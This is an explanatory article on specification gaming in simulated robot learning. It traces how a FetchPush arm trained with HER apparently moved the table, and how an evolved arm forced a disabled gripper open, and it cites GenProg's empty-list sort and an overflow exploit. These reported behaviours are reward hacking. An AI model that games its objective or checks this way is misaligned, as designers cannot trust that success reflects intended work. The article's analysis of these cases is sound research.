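# Robot arms that moved the table or forced a disabled gripper open in simulation

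## Simulated robot arms and the two reported cases

Two simulated robot arms are stock examples of specification gaming, which is behaviour that satisfies a task's stated objective but not its designer's intent. In one case, reported in 2018, an arm was supposed to slide a block across a table to a target position, but it got the block there by moving the table. The case comes from a notice Chopra posted on the software's public code page, and most people know it from a one-sentence entry in *Specification Gaming Examples*, a public list of such behaviour.

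*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) retells the other case, which comes from work by Ecarlat and colleagues in 2015. An evolutionary algorithm searched for many different ways to move a small box around on a table with a robot arm. The researchers then disabled the arm's gripper, so that the controller could no longer open or close it, and expected only clumsy pushing. Instead, the search found movements in which the arm swept across the table and hit the box, forcing the gripper's closed fingers apart so that they gripped it.

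Both cases are still useful because each can be described in one sentence and depends on a physical detail that is easy to get wrong when building a simulated scene. But they are old and come from small, hand-built scenes, so they don't show what robot learning can do now.

### What the simulator computes

A physics simulator is a program that works out how objects would move. It stores the positions and velocities of everything that can move, which together make up the state, and it advances this state in very short jumps of time. MuJoCo, a free simulator common in robotics research, splits each jump in two. From the current state and the current motor commands it computes accelerations, taking in gravity, the motors and every contact between surfaces. Then it uses those accelerations to move the state and the clock forward. In a simple version, with time step h, position x, velocity v and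 acceleration a, the update is:

v(new) = v + h × a

x(new) = x + h × v(new)

The block-pushing task runs on MuJoCo. Its time step, h, is 0.002 seconds, according to *Push*, the current documentation from the Farama Foundation, which maintains the task. After one step, a block falling from rest is moving at about 0.02 metres per second and has dropped about 0.04 millimetres. After 500 steps, or one simulated second, it has dropped about 4.9 metres, much as a real block would.

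Contact is harder to simulate. At each step the simulator looks for shapes that touch or overlap and computes forces that push them apart. If the time step is too long, one object can sink into another before the program registers the contact, and the correcting push then adds energy that a real collision would not. Lehman and colleagues describe soft simulated creatures that moved because of this error. Their lowest cells sank into the floor between steps, and the upward corrections made them vibrate across the ground.

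Neither case, as described, needs faulty physics, although Lehman and colleagues class the gripper case as an exploited bug. A table that is free to slide will slide if pushed hard enough, whether it is simulated or real.

Whether an object is free to slide depends on how the scene's author built it. The solid objects in a scene are called bodies, and each has a mass and usually one or more shapes that can collide with other shapes. MuJoCo's *Overview* describes the bodies as a tree that starts from an immovable "world". In a robot arm, the upper arm branches off the shoulder, the forearm off the upper arm, and so on down to the fingers.

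A joint defines how a body can move relative to its parent in that tree. A hinge lets the body turn about one axis, and a slide lets it travel along one line. A ball joint allows any rotation. A free joint allows three directions of travel and three of rotation, so it suits a loose block. A body with no joint moves rigidly with its parent, so if its parent is the world, it stays fixed however hard the arm pushes.

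An actuator is a simulated motor that applies force at a joint. Nearly every joint on a working robot has a motor, but a joint can also move without one, as a door hinge does when someone leans on the door. Similarly, taking away a simulated finger's motor command does not by itself take away its joint, so an outside force can still move the finger.

Friction is the force along a surface that resists sliding. In the textbook model, it cannot exceed μ × N, where N is the force pressing the two surfaces together and μ is a number that depends on the materials. A one-kilogram block on a level table presses down with about 9.8 newtons, so if μ = 0.5, it stays put until something pushes it sideways with more than about 4.9 newtons. Friction acts on both surfaces, so while the block slides, it drags the table in the direction of the push with the same 4.9 newtons. This drag may move the table if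 it has a suitable joint, but not if it has no joint.

Friction is also what makes a gripper work. A two-fingered gripper has two fingers that face each other, and it holds an object by squeezing it from both sides. If each finger presses with force N, the grip can carry a mass m as long as

2 × μ × N ≥ m × g,

where g is the acceleration of gravity. With μ = 0.5, a box of 100 grams needs about one newton from each finger. The condition is about the pressure on the box and leaves open where the pressure comes from. Normally it comes from a motor. In Farama's *Pick And Place*, a sister of the pushing task, the controller can open and close the gripper to grasp a block. The pushing task locks the gripper closed, which turns the hand into a blunt poker.

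In the second case, "disabled" means that the controller can no longer open or close the gripper, though other forces may still move the fingers.

### How learning and evolution find a controller

In both cases, engineers used a search to find the arm's movements instead of programming them by hand. The search adjusts a controller. In the block-pushing task, the controller is a policy, a learned rule that turns what the robot observes into its next action.

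The observation in Farama's current version is a list of 25 numbers covering the positions and velocities of the gripper and the block, the block's rotation and the displacement of each finger. The policy also receives the coordinates of the target. Its action is a list of four numbers. Three specify a small displacement of the gripper, and the fourth controls opening and closing, which has no effect here because the gripper stays shut. The simulator calculates the joint angles needed to put the gripper in the specified position. The policy chooses an action 25 times per simulated second, each lasting 20 simulator steps, and an attempt ends by default after 50 actions, or two simulated seconds. None of the 25 numbers gives the position of the table, presumably because whoever chose them assumed the table would never move.

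Reinforcement learning improves a policy by trial and error. The policy starts out more or less random. After each action the program computes a number called the reward, and over many attempts the learning algorithm changes the policy so that actions leading to more reward become more likely. An untrained policy fails at nearly all its attempts, so it has little to learn from if only success earns a reward. The arm in the table case learned with Hindsight Experience Replay (HER), which eases this problem by relabelling a failed attempt as a success, as if the goal had been wherever the object ended up.

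Evolutionary search starts with a population of controllers, gives each one a score called its fitness, copies the better ones with small random changes, and repeats. It doesn't use a step-by-step reward. Lehman and colleagues give the example of a legged robot whose fitness is the distance it walks before it falls. The search breeds from the controllers that got farthest, in the hope that their offspring will get farther. The gripper case used MAP-Elites, an evolutionary algorithm that keeps the best controller found for each of many different outcomes. For the arm, the outcomes were the places on the table where the box could end up.

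Reinforcement learning and evolutionary search both keep whatever behavior scores well, however the arm physically achieves it. A designer who wants to rule out a method has to do so through the score or the simulated scene, because the search has no other information about what the designer intended.

Karl Sims had this problem in 1994 when he evolved simulated creatures made of blocks. He scored them on their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds, hoping for limbs or snake-like motion. The search instead produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over, some of them adding a somersault to cover more ground. The physics of the fall was correct. Sims prevented this behavior by letting each creature settle before scoring its motion.

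### Rewards, success tests and specification gaming

In the block-pushing task the score is very simple. Let d be the straight-line distance between the block and the target. The task's success test, meaning the condition under which an attempt counts as solved, is d < 0.05 metres. Farama documents two ways of turning this distance into a reward:

- The sparse reward, which is the default, is 0 when the block passes the success test and −1 when it does not.
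- The dense reward is −d, so that every centimetre nearer counts.

Under the sparse reward, a policy that never gets the block to the target receives a total of −50 over a 50-action attempt. A policy that has the block off target for the first 20 actions and then keeps it in place receives −20. Under the dense reward, a policy receives −0.1 for each action that leaves the block ten centimetres from the target.

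Each rule uses only two positions, and neither refers to the arm or the table. A designer who reads d < 0.05 as "the arm has pushed the block to the target" is assuming the pushing, which the rule doesn't check. This assumption is usually harmless, because when only the arm and the block can move, there are few other ways to bring the block to the target. It fails when the scene allows a motion the designer hadn't considered.

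In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) compare this sort of failure to a student who is rewarded for doing well on homework and copies someone else's answers. The student scores well without learning anything, because the teacher wanted learning but could only mark whether the answers were right.

Their robotics example is a simulated arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward was the height of the red block's bottom face, which increases when the block sits on top of another. It also increases when the arm turns the block over, and the arm learned to do that instead. They suggest changing only the reward formula, so that it also requires the red block's top face to be above its bottom face and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block.

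The table and the gripper fit less neatly, because in both cases something in the scene moved that the designers had assumed would stay put. Krakovna and colleagues use "task specification" broadly enough to cover this, including the choice of training environment as well as the reward. They point out that the false assumptions behind a bad specification are often details the designer never considered. On that reading, a table that can slide is as much a part of the specification as the formula for d. This seems right, since the search works with the scene and the score together, and a flaw in either can allow an unwanted solution.

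Krakovna and colleagues note that an unforeseen solution of this kind is a good sign when the aim is to test a learning algorithm, because the algorithm has found a new way to achieve the objective it was given. It becomes a problem when someone wants the robot to do the intended task.

*Key Concepts in AI Safety*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, defines gaming more harshly, as the use of techniques "totally disconnected from what the operator wanted". That fits a racing boat that loops around a harbour collecting points, but it is too strong for the robot arms, which did get the block to its target and the box to many places. The problem was how they did it. The gripper experiment was specifically about how the arm would move the box, since the researchers had disabled the gripper to rule out grasping.

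A later version of the public list, headed *Goal Misgeneralisation*, gives the intended goal of each case beside the goal that the score expressed. For the table, the designer wanted the arm to move a block to a target position on a table, and the score rewarded a small distance between the block and "the target point on the table". For the gripper, the intended goal was to move a box without using the gripper, and the stated goal was to move a box to a target location. The gripper entry is slightly inaccurate, because the search was for ways to reach as many different locations as possible, not one target. Both entries still show correctly that the score left out the restriction the designers cared about.

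An account of either case needs to explain two things that the reports leave out. The first is which parts of the scene the designers wrongly assumed were fixed, and what would have held those parts still. The second is how the way the goal was measured contributed to the result, since a "target point on the table" could mean a place in the room or a spot on the table top that moves with the table.

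## The arm that moved the table

The account of the table case rests on one row of *Specification Gaming Examples*, titled "Block moving". In it, an arm trained with HER to slide a block to a target "achieves the goal by moving the table itself". The row lists the author as "Chopra, 2018", and the source is issue number 920 in the GitHub project for OpenAI Gym, a collection of tasks for testing reinforcement learning. The issue concerned one of those tasks, FetchPush-v0. On GitHub, a site for sharing code, users post issues to report faults or ask questions, so Chopra was probably writing to the task's maintainers rather than presenting a research result.

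The row also credits Matthew Rahtz, who apparently passed the example on to the list and later co-wrote the 2020 article on specification gaming with Krakovna and colleagues. It names no paper and gives no success rate or number of training runs. It also has no video link, although many of the neighbouring rows do. The row doesn't explain how the arm moved the table. The gripper could have caught an edge, pressed down on the surface and dragged it, or pushed the block so hard that the table moved too.

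This is enough to believe that the behaviour happened at least once, since the row points to a specific version of a public task that other people could run. It isn't enough to support any quantitative claim. The arm may have moved the table in nearly every attempt or in only a few, and a second training run might have led to ordinary pushing.

FetchPush was new at the time. OpenAI's technical report on the task, *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (2018), came out on 26 February. Krakovna presented the list on her blog on 2 April, in *Specification gaming examples in AI* (2018). The row gives only the year of Chopra's notice, so the example may have been on the list from the start or been added later.

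The later version of the list, *Goal Misgeneralisation*, also changes the wording. Its task is to "move" a block rather than slide one, and its arm learns to move "the table rather than the block". "Move" is the safer word because OpenAI released a separate sliding task called FetchSlide.

### The FetchPush task

FetchPush was one of eight simulated robotics environments released with OpenAI's *Ingredients for robotics research*. Each environment consists of a simulated scene and the rules of a task, which define what the policy observes, what it can do and how the program computes the reward. Four use a model of the Fetch robot, which has an arm with seven joints and a gripper with two parallel fingers. The other four use a model of a human-like robot hand.

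In FetchSlide, the target is beyond the arm's reach on a long, slippery table, so the arm has to hit a puck and let friction stop it in the right place. If Chopra's notice was about FetchPush, as listed, the target was within reach and the arm could have stayed in contact with the block the whole way.

In Farama's current version, an attempt starts with the gripper 55.5 cm above the floor and the block resting on the table at a height of 42 cm. The program picks the block's horizontal position at random from a 30 cm square centred under the gripper, and redraws it until the block is more than 10 cm from the centre. It picks the target's horizontal position from the same square, so the block and target can be up to 42 cm apart horizontally, the length of the square's diagonal.

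Once the block reaches the target, the arm has to keep it there until time runs out. If the table carried the block through the target and kept moving, the arm would earn the better reward for only a moment. To score well, the arm would have to bring the table to rest with the block at the target.

In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) used an earlier set of tasks with the same robot and let each action request up to 5 cm of gripper movement in each direction. Their simulator pulled the gripper towards the requested position with a constraint, a rule the physics program tries to satisfy, instead of calculating what each motor could deliver. They concede that this isn't fully physically plausible, though the resulting movements worked on a real robot. A gripper moved this way may push harder than a real arm could, which would make a heavy table easier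 to shift.

Of the task's two rewards, OpenAI encouraged people to use the sparse one, because it considered sparse rewards more realistic for robotics.

Andrychowicz and colleagues also preferred a simple reward because designing a more elaborate one takes expert knowledge and isn't possible when the designers don't know what acceptable behaviour might look like. They tried several rewards based on distance, but none produced a policy that solved any of their tasks. One explanation they offer is that such a reward penalises every push in the wrong direction, so an arm that still pushes inaccurately can learn not to touch the box. They saw this in some of their experiments.

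The sparse reward is appealing because the designer only has to describe the result. But even in the original experiments, the arm did not always do what the task's name suggests. Andrychowicz and colleagues describe the behaviour it learned as a mixture of pushing and rolling.

The list doesn't record which reward Chopra's arm trained on. The later version describes the flawed objective as minimising a distance, which taken literally means the dense reward. The sparse reward is more likely, because it was the default and HER was designed to make sparse rewards usable. Moving the table to bring the block to the target would have satisfied either reward, provided that the target didn't move with the table.

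### How HER learns from a failed attempt

Andrychowicz and colleagues use a toy problem to show how hard it is to learn from a sparse reward. A program must turn a row of n bits, each 0 or 1, into a given target row by flipping one bit at a time. It receives −1 for every step on which the rows don't match. With 40 bits there are about a trillion rows, so a program that flips bits at random will almost never receive any other reward. In their test, a standard learning algorithm solved the problem only for rows of up to 13 bits, but with HER added it solved rows of up to 50.

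This example, with invented numbers, shows how HER's relabelling would work in FetchPush if the table could slide. The target is 20 cm to the left of the block. The policy flails for ten actions. Then the gripper catches the table and pushes it straight ahead 0.6 cm per action for the next 20 actions, slowly enough for friction to carry the block along. The block ends up 12 cm ahead of where it started and stays there for the remaining 20 actions.

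1. The program saves a record of each of the 50 actions. A record holds the situation before the action, the action itself, the situation after it and the target.
2. It computes the rewards for the real target. The block finishes √(12² + 20²) = 23.3 cm from it and was never within 5 cm, so every action receives −1 and the total is −50.
3. It picks a substitute target. In the simplest version of HER, this is the place where the block ended up, 12 cm ahead of the start.
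4. It computes the rewards again for the substitute. After 11 pushes the block has moved 6.6 cm and is still 5.4 cm short. After the twelfth push, which is action 22, it is 4.8 cm short and passes the success test. Actions 1 to 21 receive −1 and actions 22 to 50 receive 0, for a total of −21.
5. It stores both sets of records and trains the policy on random samples from the store.

The relabelled records are still accurate. The target affects which actions the policy selects but not the physics, so the same movements would have carried the block to the same place whatever the target. To make use of these records, the learning algorithm has to be "off-policy", meaning that it can learn from actions selected by a different policy, or by the same policy with a different target.

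Andrychowicz and colleagues used Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG), an off-policy algorithm that trains two neural networks together, an actor and a critic. The actor is the policy. The critic estimates how much reward will follow if the arm takes a given action in a given situation with a given target. Training adjusts the actor to choose actions that the critic estimates will bring more reward.

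The critic learns by working backwards. For each record, its estimate should equal the reward r for that action plus a slightly reduced estimate for the situation that came next:

estimate = r + 0.98 × (next estimate)

In the relabelled attempt, action 22 brings the block within range and everything after it earns 0, so its estimate should settle at 0. Action 21 comes one step earlier and should settle at −1 + 0.98 × 0 = −1. Action 20 should settle at −1 + 0.98 × (−1) = −1.98. By the same calculation, the estimate for action 11, where the gripper first pushes the table, is about −10. If the block never reaches its target after an action, that action's estimate is −50, because −1 repeated forever with this discount adds up to −1 / (1 − 0.98).

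Training therefore favors a critic that rates a push against the table far above doing nothing when the target is 12 cm straight ahead. The original records of the same push, with the target on the left, still end in failure.

Andrychowicz and colleagues got better results with a variant that gives each action several substitute targets, drawn from the block's later positions in the same attempt. With four substitutes, the 50 actions in the example would yield 250 records, 200 of them relabelled. An action in the middle of the push might get targets at 5, 9 and 12 cm, so one accident provides examples for a range of distances.

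In their experiments, DDPG alone failed at pushing, sliding and pick-and-place, while DDPG with HER solved all three almost perfectly. They trained each version five times from different random starting points, for 200 rounds of 800 attempts each. They counted a push as successful if the box finished within 7 cm of the target, so their figures aren't directly comparable with results on FetchPush, where the limit is 5 cm.

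### From an accident to a method

The list has nothing on how the training went, so we can only infer how Chopra's arm came to move the table. But HER could have led to it fairly naturally.

To choose a substitute target, HER needs a rule that turns any situation into a goal that the situation satisfies. For the Fetch tasks, the rule uses only the object's position. FetchPush gives the learning algorithm this position as three coordinates, labeled "achieved goal". If a block moves 12 cm, these coordinates are the same whether it slid across a still table or rode on a moving one, so HER relabels both attempts in the same way.

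Table motion might also have been more common than pushing early in training. Relabelling is informative only if the block moves. When the arm misses the block, the substitute target is the block's starting position, every action receives a reward of 0, and the critic learns nothing about how to move a block. The block in the original experiments was 5 cm wide, so a gripper moving at random would often miss it, but the table is much bigger. In the current version, the gripper starts 13.5 cm above the centre of the block. If each action can move it by up to 5 cm, as in the original experiments, three downward moves would nearly bring it to the tabletop. In a scene where the table can slide, many of the first useful records could therefore come from the arm hitting the table by accident.

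Moving the table may be easier to learn, too. To push a block left, the gripper has to reach the block's right side and press near the middle, or the block spins away. A sliding table carries the block in the same direction, wherever the block sits on it. The policy can't observe the table, but it only needs the positions of the block and the target to keep pushing the table until the two match.

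The policy could then learn to move the table for new targets. Accidental table movements of different lengths and directions are stored as successes for different targets, and the networks can estimate what to do for targets in between. Eventually the policy receives a real target 15 cm ahead and moves the table by 15 cm. This earns the ordinary reward without any relabelling, and further training strengthens the behaviour just as it would strengthen proper pushing.

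OpenAI's researchers pointed out that substituting targets biases the records that the algorithm learns from. *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* gives the extreme case of an action with a random outcome. Relabelling turns whatever place the action leads to into the target, so in hindsight the action looks perfect every time, though it would be useless for reaching any particular place. OpenAI had not found that this bias caused trouble in practice.

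A knock against the table could be an action of this sort. If the table skidded unpredictably, HER would make the critic overrate the knock, and the policy would keep hitting the table and missing its targets. This training failure would show up in the success rate. According to the list, however, the arm achieved the goal. If so, the table must have moved predictably enough for the arm to steer the block to at least some real targets. The number of such targets is unknown and would depend partly on which directions the table could move in. For example, a table that slid only forwards and backwards would not help the arm move the block to a target at the side.

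The fault lies in the reward rather than in HER, because the reward would have counted a moved table as a success under any learning algorithm. But a method that is good at finding solutions under a sparse reward will also be good at finding unwanted ones, and HER is such a method because it lets the arm build on accidents. DDPG without HER never learned to push at all, so it might well have failed to learn to move the table in the same scene.

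The case doesn't cast much doubt on the original HER results either. Andrychowicz and colleagues report no moving table, and they used an earlier version of the tasks. They also tested one policy on a physical Fetch robot, although it was trained for pick-and-place, not pushing. It succeeded in two of five trials, and in all five after they retrained it with random errors of about 1 cm in the positions it observed. A policy that depended on sliding the table would have had difficulty in such a trial unless the table was light enough to move.

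### The environment since 2018

For an arm to move the table in FetchPush-v0, the table must have had some freedom to move, since a body with no joint stays fixed to its parent. A later version might have removed that freedom, but the documentation neither confirms this nor rules it out, because Farama's version history for the task begins with v1.

| Version | What changed, according to Farama |
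|---|---|
| v1 | Depends on mujoco_py, an older link between MuJoCo and the Python programming language that nobody maintains any more |
| v2 | Uses the newer link, which MuJoCo's own team maintains |
| v3 | Fixes a fault that kept the scene from resetting properly between attempts |
| v4 | Fixes starting positions that did not match the documentation |

The task probably went from v0 to v1 while OpenAI still maintained it. The Farama Foundation's *Release Notes* begin in January 2022, when volunteers moved the robotics environments out of OpenAI Gym into a separate package, now called Gymnasium-Robotics. When v2 was released in September 2022, the versions that depended on mujoco_py were already the old ones. Developers normally change the version number after any change that could affect results, so the existence of a v1 is weak evidence that anyone fixed the table.

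When the maintainers introduced the new versions in 2022, they checked them by training policies with HER on both the old and new versions and comparing the results. This is a sensible test of whether a task has become harder or easier, but it wouldn't necessarily reveal a movable table, because an attempt that succeeds by moving the table counts the same as one that succeeds by pushing the block.

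The two most recent versions both correct how an attempt begins. The Farama Foundation's *Releases* page lists v3 under release 1.3, as a fix for results that people could not reproduce, and v4 under release 1.3.2, as a fix for a fault that v3 had left or introduced. piwheels' *gymnasium-robotics* page dates release 1.3.0 to October 2024. In a scene with a movable table, a faulty reset could leave the table where the last attempt had moved it, so the next attempt would begin with the table out of place. Nothing in the release notes suggests that this happened in FetchPush, and none of them, from the first in 2022 up to 1.4.1, mentions any change to the table that the block stands on.

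FetchPush is still part of the package, whose newest release as of February 2026 was 1.4.2. The task is recognisably the one from 2018, with locked fingers, a 5 cm limit and the sparse reward as the default. Farama's documentation lists the coordinates of the robot's base, which is always fixed, but doesn't specify whether the table can move. Finding that out requires checking the file that defines the scene. Repeating what Chopra reported would require a copy of OpenAI Gym from early 2018, since the current documentation doesn't cover v0.

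## The arm that forced its disabled gripper open

The gripper case has a better source than the table case. Lehman and colleagues compiled their collection by asking for stories on the mailing lists of people who work on digital evolution. They received 90 submissions, published 32 anecdotes and made the people behind each chosen submission co-authors. Ecarlat isn't a co-author, but Stephane Doncieux, Leni Le Goff and Carlos Maestre are. All three belonged to ISIR, a robotics laboratory in Paris whose website held a copy of Ecarlat's 2015 paper. Antoine Cully, another co-author, had worked there in 2015. The account therefore probably comes from people who ran the experiment or worked alongside those who did.

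The account is still short, with one paragraph, four pictures and a link to a video. It doesn't name the robot or the simulator, or give the controller's parameters or the number of movements the search tried. It also doesn't give the number of forced grasps, though it mentions "ways" of hitting the box, so there was presumably more than one. Lehman and colleagues describe their selection as a "greatest hits" collection, so we can't infer from it how often a search of this kind produces such a result.

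### The experiment with a working gripper

*Specification Gaming Examples* lists the 2015 paper as *Learning a high diversity of object manipulations through an evolutionary-based babbling*. In robotics, babbling means making many movements without a particular task and recording what each one does. The simplest way is to send random commands to the joints. Most of these movements touch nothing, and when one does hit an object, random babbling doesn't follow it with similar movements.

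*Bootstrapping interactions with objects from raw sensorimotor data* (2015), by Maestre, Cully and two colleagues at Paris laboratories, compared evolution with random babbling in a separate experiment. A simulated PR2, a robot with two seven-jointed arms, faced a table holding two boxes, a can and a ball. After each movement, the robot's camera took a picture of the scene. A movement scored well if its picture differed from the earlier ones, and the search generated new movements from the high scorers. Over about 20,000 attempts, the evolved movements clustered around the objects and shifted them far more often than random babbling did.

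In Maestre and colleagues' experiment, some objects also ended up behind the robot after a movement because the physics engine had mishandled a collision. This did no harm there, since that area was outside the camera's view. A search that recorded where each object ended up would have stored the error as a new result.

Ecarlat and colleagues recorded where their object, a small cube, ended up. Lehman and colleagues report that, with a working gripper, the search found controllers that moved the cube, grasped it and launched it into a basket in front of the robot. Nobody had to define pushing, grasping or throwing beforehand, because these are all ways of getting the cube to different places.

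### How MAP-Elites fills a grid

According to *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015), a user of MAP-Elites chooses a fitness measure, such as a robot's speed, and a set of features that distinguish kinds of solutions, such as a robot's height and weight. The algorithm divides the range of each feature into intervals to form a grid and keeps at most one solution in each cell.

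For the robot arm, the features would be the two coordinates of the cube's final position. Lehman and colleagues don't give the fitness measure, so in this invented example a controller is fitter if the gripper travels a shorter distance. The table is 40 cm square and has 16 cells, each 10 cm square. Columns run from A on the left to D on the right, and rows run from 1, nearest the robot, to 4. The cube always starts in cell B2.

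1. The algorithm begins with a few random controllers, in this case three. The first moves the gripper 90 cm and misses the cube, which stays in B2. That cell is empty, so the controller goes into it. The second knocks the cube into B3 with a path of 70 cm and goes into that cell. The third also misses, but with a path of 50 cm, so it replaces the first controller in B2.
2. The algorithm picks an occupied cell at random, say B3, and makes a copy of its controller with small random changes.
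3. It runs the copy in the simulator and notes where the cube ends up and how far the gripper travelled. This copy pushes a little farther and leaves the cube in B4, with a path of 85 cm.
4. It compares the copy with whatever is in the cell where the cube ended up. B4 is empty, so the copy stays. A second copy leaves the cube in B3 again with a path of 80 cm, and the algorithm discards it because the controller already there needs only 70 cm. A third pushes the cube diagonally into C3 with a path of 75 cm and stays.
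5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until it runs out of time or reaches some other limit.

After these six controllers, the grid looks like this:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 4 (farthest) | empty | 85 cm | empty | empty |
| Row 3 | empty | 70 cm | 75 cm | empty |
| Row 2 | empty | 50 cm | empty | empty |
| Row 1 (nearest) | empty | empty | empty | empty |

The controller in B2 never touches the cube. It is in B2 because it takes the shortest route of any controller found so far that leaves the cube where it was.

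Mouret and Clune note that a cell can stay empty either because no solution belongs in it or because the search hasn't found one. The finished grid looks the same in both cases. Someone who disables a gripper and sees many empty cells might conclude that the arm can't put the cube there, when a longer search would have filled them.

The method needs very many trials, which is one reason to run it in a simulator. It is still used for robot arms. *QDTraj* (2026) applies it to objects with moving parts, but makes the search easier by starting every movement from a candidate grasp, with the robot's hand already near the object.

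### Why a search for variety favours grasping

A push has to come from the correct side and land near the middle of the cube, so a small change to a pushing controller may send the cube somewhere quite different or make the gripper miss it.

Grasping removes most of this difficulty. As long as the gripper holds the cube firmly and doesn't rotate,

cube position = gripper position + a fixed offset.

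If a changed copy of the controller ends its movement 10 cm farther to the left, the cube ends up 10 cm farther to the left too. Placing the cube is now a matter of placing the hand, which is much easier. *Reset-free Trial-and-Error Learning for Robot Damage Recovery* (2016) uses a robot arm to explain MAP-Elites and points out that, for hand positions, engineers could fill the grid without any search. Software can calculate the joint positions that put a hand at a given point. No such ready-made calculation exists for the final position of a cube that the arm has knocked across a table.

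Suppose that one of the changed copies in the example happens to grasp the cube and carry it to D1. Its path is 240 cm long, far worse than any other in the grid, but D1 is empty, so the algorithm keeps it. Five cells are now full, and the grasping controller has a one in five chance of being the next parent. Once its descendants have filled four more cells, five of the nine possible parents are grasping controllers. If every copy kept its grip and put the cube down in a random cell, it would take about 48 copies on average to fill the 11 remaining cells:

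16 × (1/11 + 1/10 + … + 1/2 + 1) ≈ 48.

Real copies would often lose their grip, so the actual number would be higher. But the example shows why one lucky grasp can spread through the grid. The grasp doesn't have to be good, as long as it puts the cube somewhere no other controller has put it.

The advantage is larger when the target is a basket or a point in mid-air. Enough pushes could in principle move the cube almost anywhere within reach on a flat table, but no push along the table top can lift it. The successful throw suggests that the experiment either included some targets beyond the table top or let the researchers see such throws in some other way.

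This is why it matters that *Goal Misgeneralisation* names only one target location. If B4 were the only target, the controller in the example that pushes the cube straight ahead would already have solved the task, and scoring the search on distance to B4 would not reward a grasp over a push. A search with one target might still find a grasp, particularly if that target were hard to reach by pushing. But grasping was so valuable in the experiment that Lehman and colleagues describe because the instruction was to reach as many places as possible.

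### The forced grasp

In the follow-up experiment with the disabled gripper, the search still collected different final positions for the cube. Pushing alone would probably have left many of the more distant or awkward cells empty.

The pictures in Lehman and colleagues' article follow one of the movements that the search found instead:

1. The arm is in its starting position, with the gripper closed.
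2. The arm pushes the box towards its own base.
3. The gripper moves closer to the base and then sweeps quickly across the table. It hits the box, which forces the fingers open and ends up between them.
4. The arm moves the gripper to another position, still holding the box.

The push in the second stage puts the box where the sweep can hit it. The account doesn't explain why the gripper then moves closer to the base, but it may be to leave room to build up speed.

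A movement with this many parts is unlikely to appear all at once from random changes. MAP-Elites makes it easier to assemble because it keeps controllers that are useful for other cells. In the invented grid, a controller that only pushes the box towards the base would be kept in row 1. A later copy could add a sweep after the push, and if the sweep forced the fingers open, the copy could carry the box into an empty cell. Mouret and Clune call it "goal switching" when a solution for one cell leads to a solution for a distant one. They cite an experiment by Nguyen and colleagues in which MAP-Elites found better solutions for each cell than separate searches did. Nobody has published the ancestry of the forced grasp, so this account of how it evolved is a guess.

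The arm sweeps its gripper across the table and hits the box, which forces the gripper open. Some retellings wrongly say that it bangs the gripper on the table. Both the 2018 and 2020 versions of Lehman and colleagues' article say it hits the box, as do both versions of the public list. The difference matters because a blow from the table might open the fingers but would leave nothing between them, while the box can wedge them apart and then be in the right place for them to grip. Something must still have pressed the fingers against the box afterwards, and that depends on how the simulator treated the disabled joints.

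The date of the experiment is uncertain. *Specification Gaming Examples* cites the 2015 paper as the original source and credits Lehman and colleagues for passing the example on. Lehman and colleagues cite the same paper for the search in general and for the results with a working gripper, but they give no separate citation for the follow-up with the disabled gripper. The follow-up may be in the 2015 paper, or the laboratory may have run it later and first described it in the 2018 collection. "Ecarlat and colleagues, as described by Lehman and colleagues" is therefore a safer citation than the 2015 paper alone.

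### A disabled motor that nobody knew about

Lehman and colleagues follow the gripper case with an older one they call similar. In 1996 David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen were evolving neural networks to control OSCAR-6, a simulated robot arm that had to reach a target point in mid-air. Just after they modified the simulator, evolution began taking five times as long.

When they watched the arm, they found that the change to the simulator had exposed a bug. The arm's main motor was completely disabled, so the arm couldn't turn directly towards targets far from its starting direction. The evolved networks still got it there by slowly turning its elbow away from the target and then whipping it back, so that the arm's inertia turned the whole robot a little towards the target. The arm repeated this until it reached the target.

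Friction at the base would explain why the first half of the movement had to be slow. Turning the elbow puts a twisting force, or torque, on the rest of the arm, and the torque grows with the acceleration:

torque = moment of inertia × angular acceleration.

In an example with invented numbers, which ignores the shape of the rest of the arm, the forearm has a moment of inertia of 0.1 kg·m² and the base turns only when the torque on it exceeds 2 newton-metres. A slow swing with an angular acceleration of 5 radians per second squared produces 0.5 newton-metres, so the base stays still. If the forearm then swings back fast and stops with a deceleration of 50 radians per second squared, it produces 5 newton-metres and turns the base. The fast swing has to stop more abruptly than it starts, because starting it twists the base the wrong way. With no friction or other resistance at the base, moving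 the elbow out and back would leave the arm facing its original direction.

The main joint of OSCAR-6 had lost its motor but could still turn, and the search found a way to turn it with force from the elbow motor. People do something similar when they jerk an office chair across a floor without touching the ground. In the gripper simulation, the controller could no longer open the fingers, but they could still move, and the search found a way to force them open by colliding the arm with the box.

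OSCAR-6 is not a case of specification gaming, though. Moriarty and Miikkulainen wanted the arm to reach the target, it did, and they hadn't meant to forbid the use of inertia. They also had a warning that something was wrong, because the search had slowed so much. A researcher who checked only whether the final networks reached their targets could have missed the dead motor. The forced grasp would be even harder to notice from the results alone, since it fills more of the grid, which looks like a successful search.

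### Why Lehman and colleagues call it debugging

Lehman and colleagues sort most of their stories about thwarted researchers into two groups. In one, which they call "misspecified fitness functions", the score doesn't measure what the researcher wanted. For example, a program called GenProg had to repair faulty sorting software, and the tests checked only whether the output was sorted. GenProg made the software always return an empty list, which counted as sorted.

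The other group, "unintended debugging", covers searches that reveal faults in a simulation or in hardware by exploiting them. Robert Feldt's 1997 aircraft-braking simulation is an example. The search produced a force too large for the computer to store, so the number rolled over to zero and the simulator reported an extremely gentle landing.

The researchers put the gripper and OSCAR-6 in the debugging group without explaining why. The most likely reason is that the score in the gripper experiment was sound, since it produced the controllers they asked for, which put the box in many places. Their attempt to prevent grasping failed because their change to the simulated arm stopped the controller from opening the gripper but didn't stop the box from forcing it open. On this view, the forced grasp is like a failed software test because it revealed that the gripper was not as disabled as they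 thought.

The public list instead attributes the behavior to the stated goal, which left out the ban on using the gripper. This is also fair, because scoring any movement that opened the fingers as a failure would have ruled out the forced grasp just as well as making the fingers immovable.

"Debugging" describes OSCAR-6 better than it describes the gripper experiment. OSCAR-6 involved an actual software mistake, though the search worked around it and didn't benefit from it. The search did benefit in the gripper experiment, but the only mistake there may have been in the researchers' expectations, since a real robot hand's fingers can also give way when something hits them hard enough, if nothing locks them in place.

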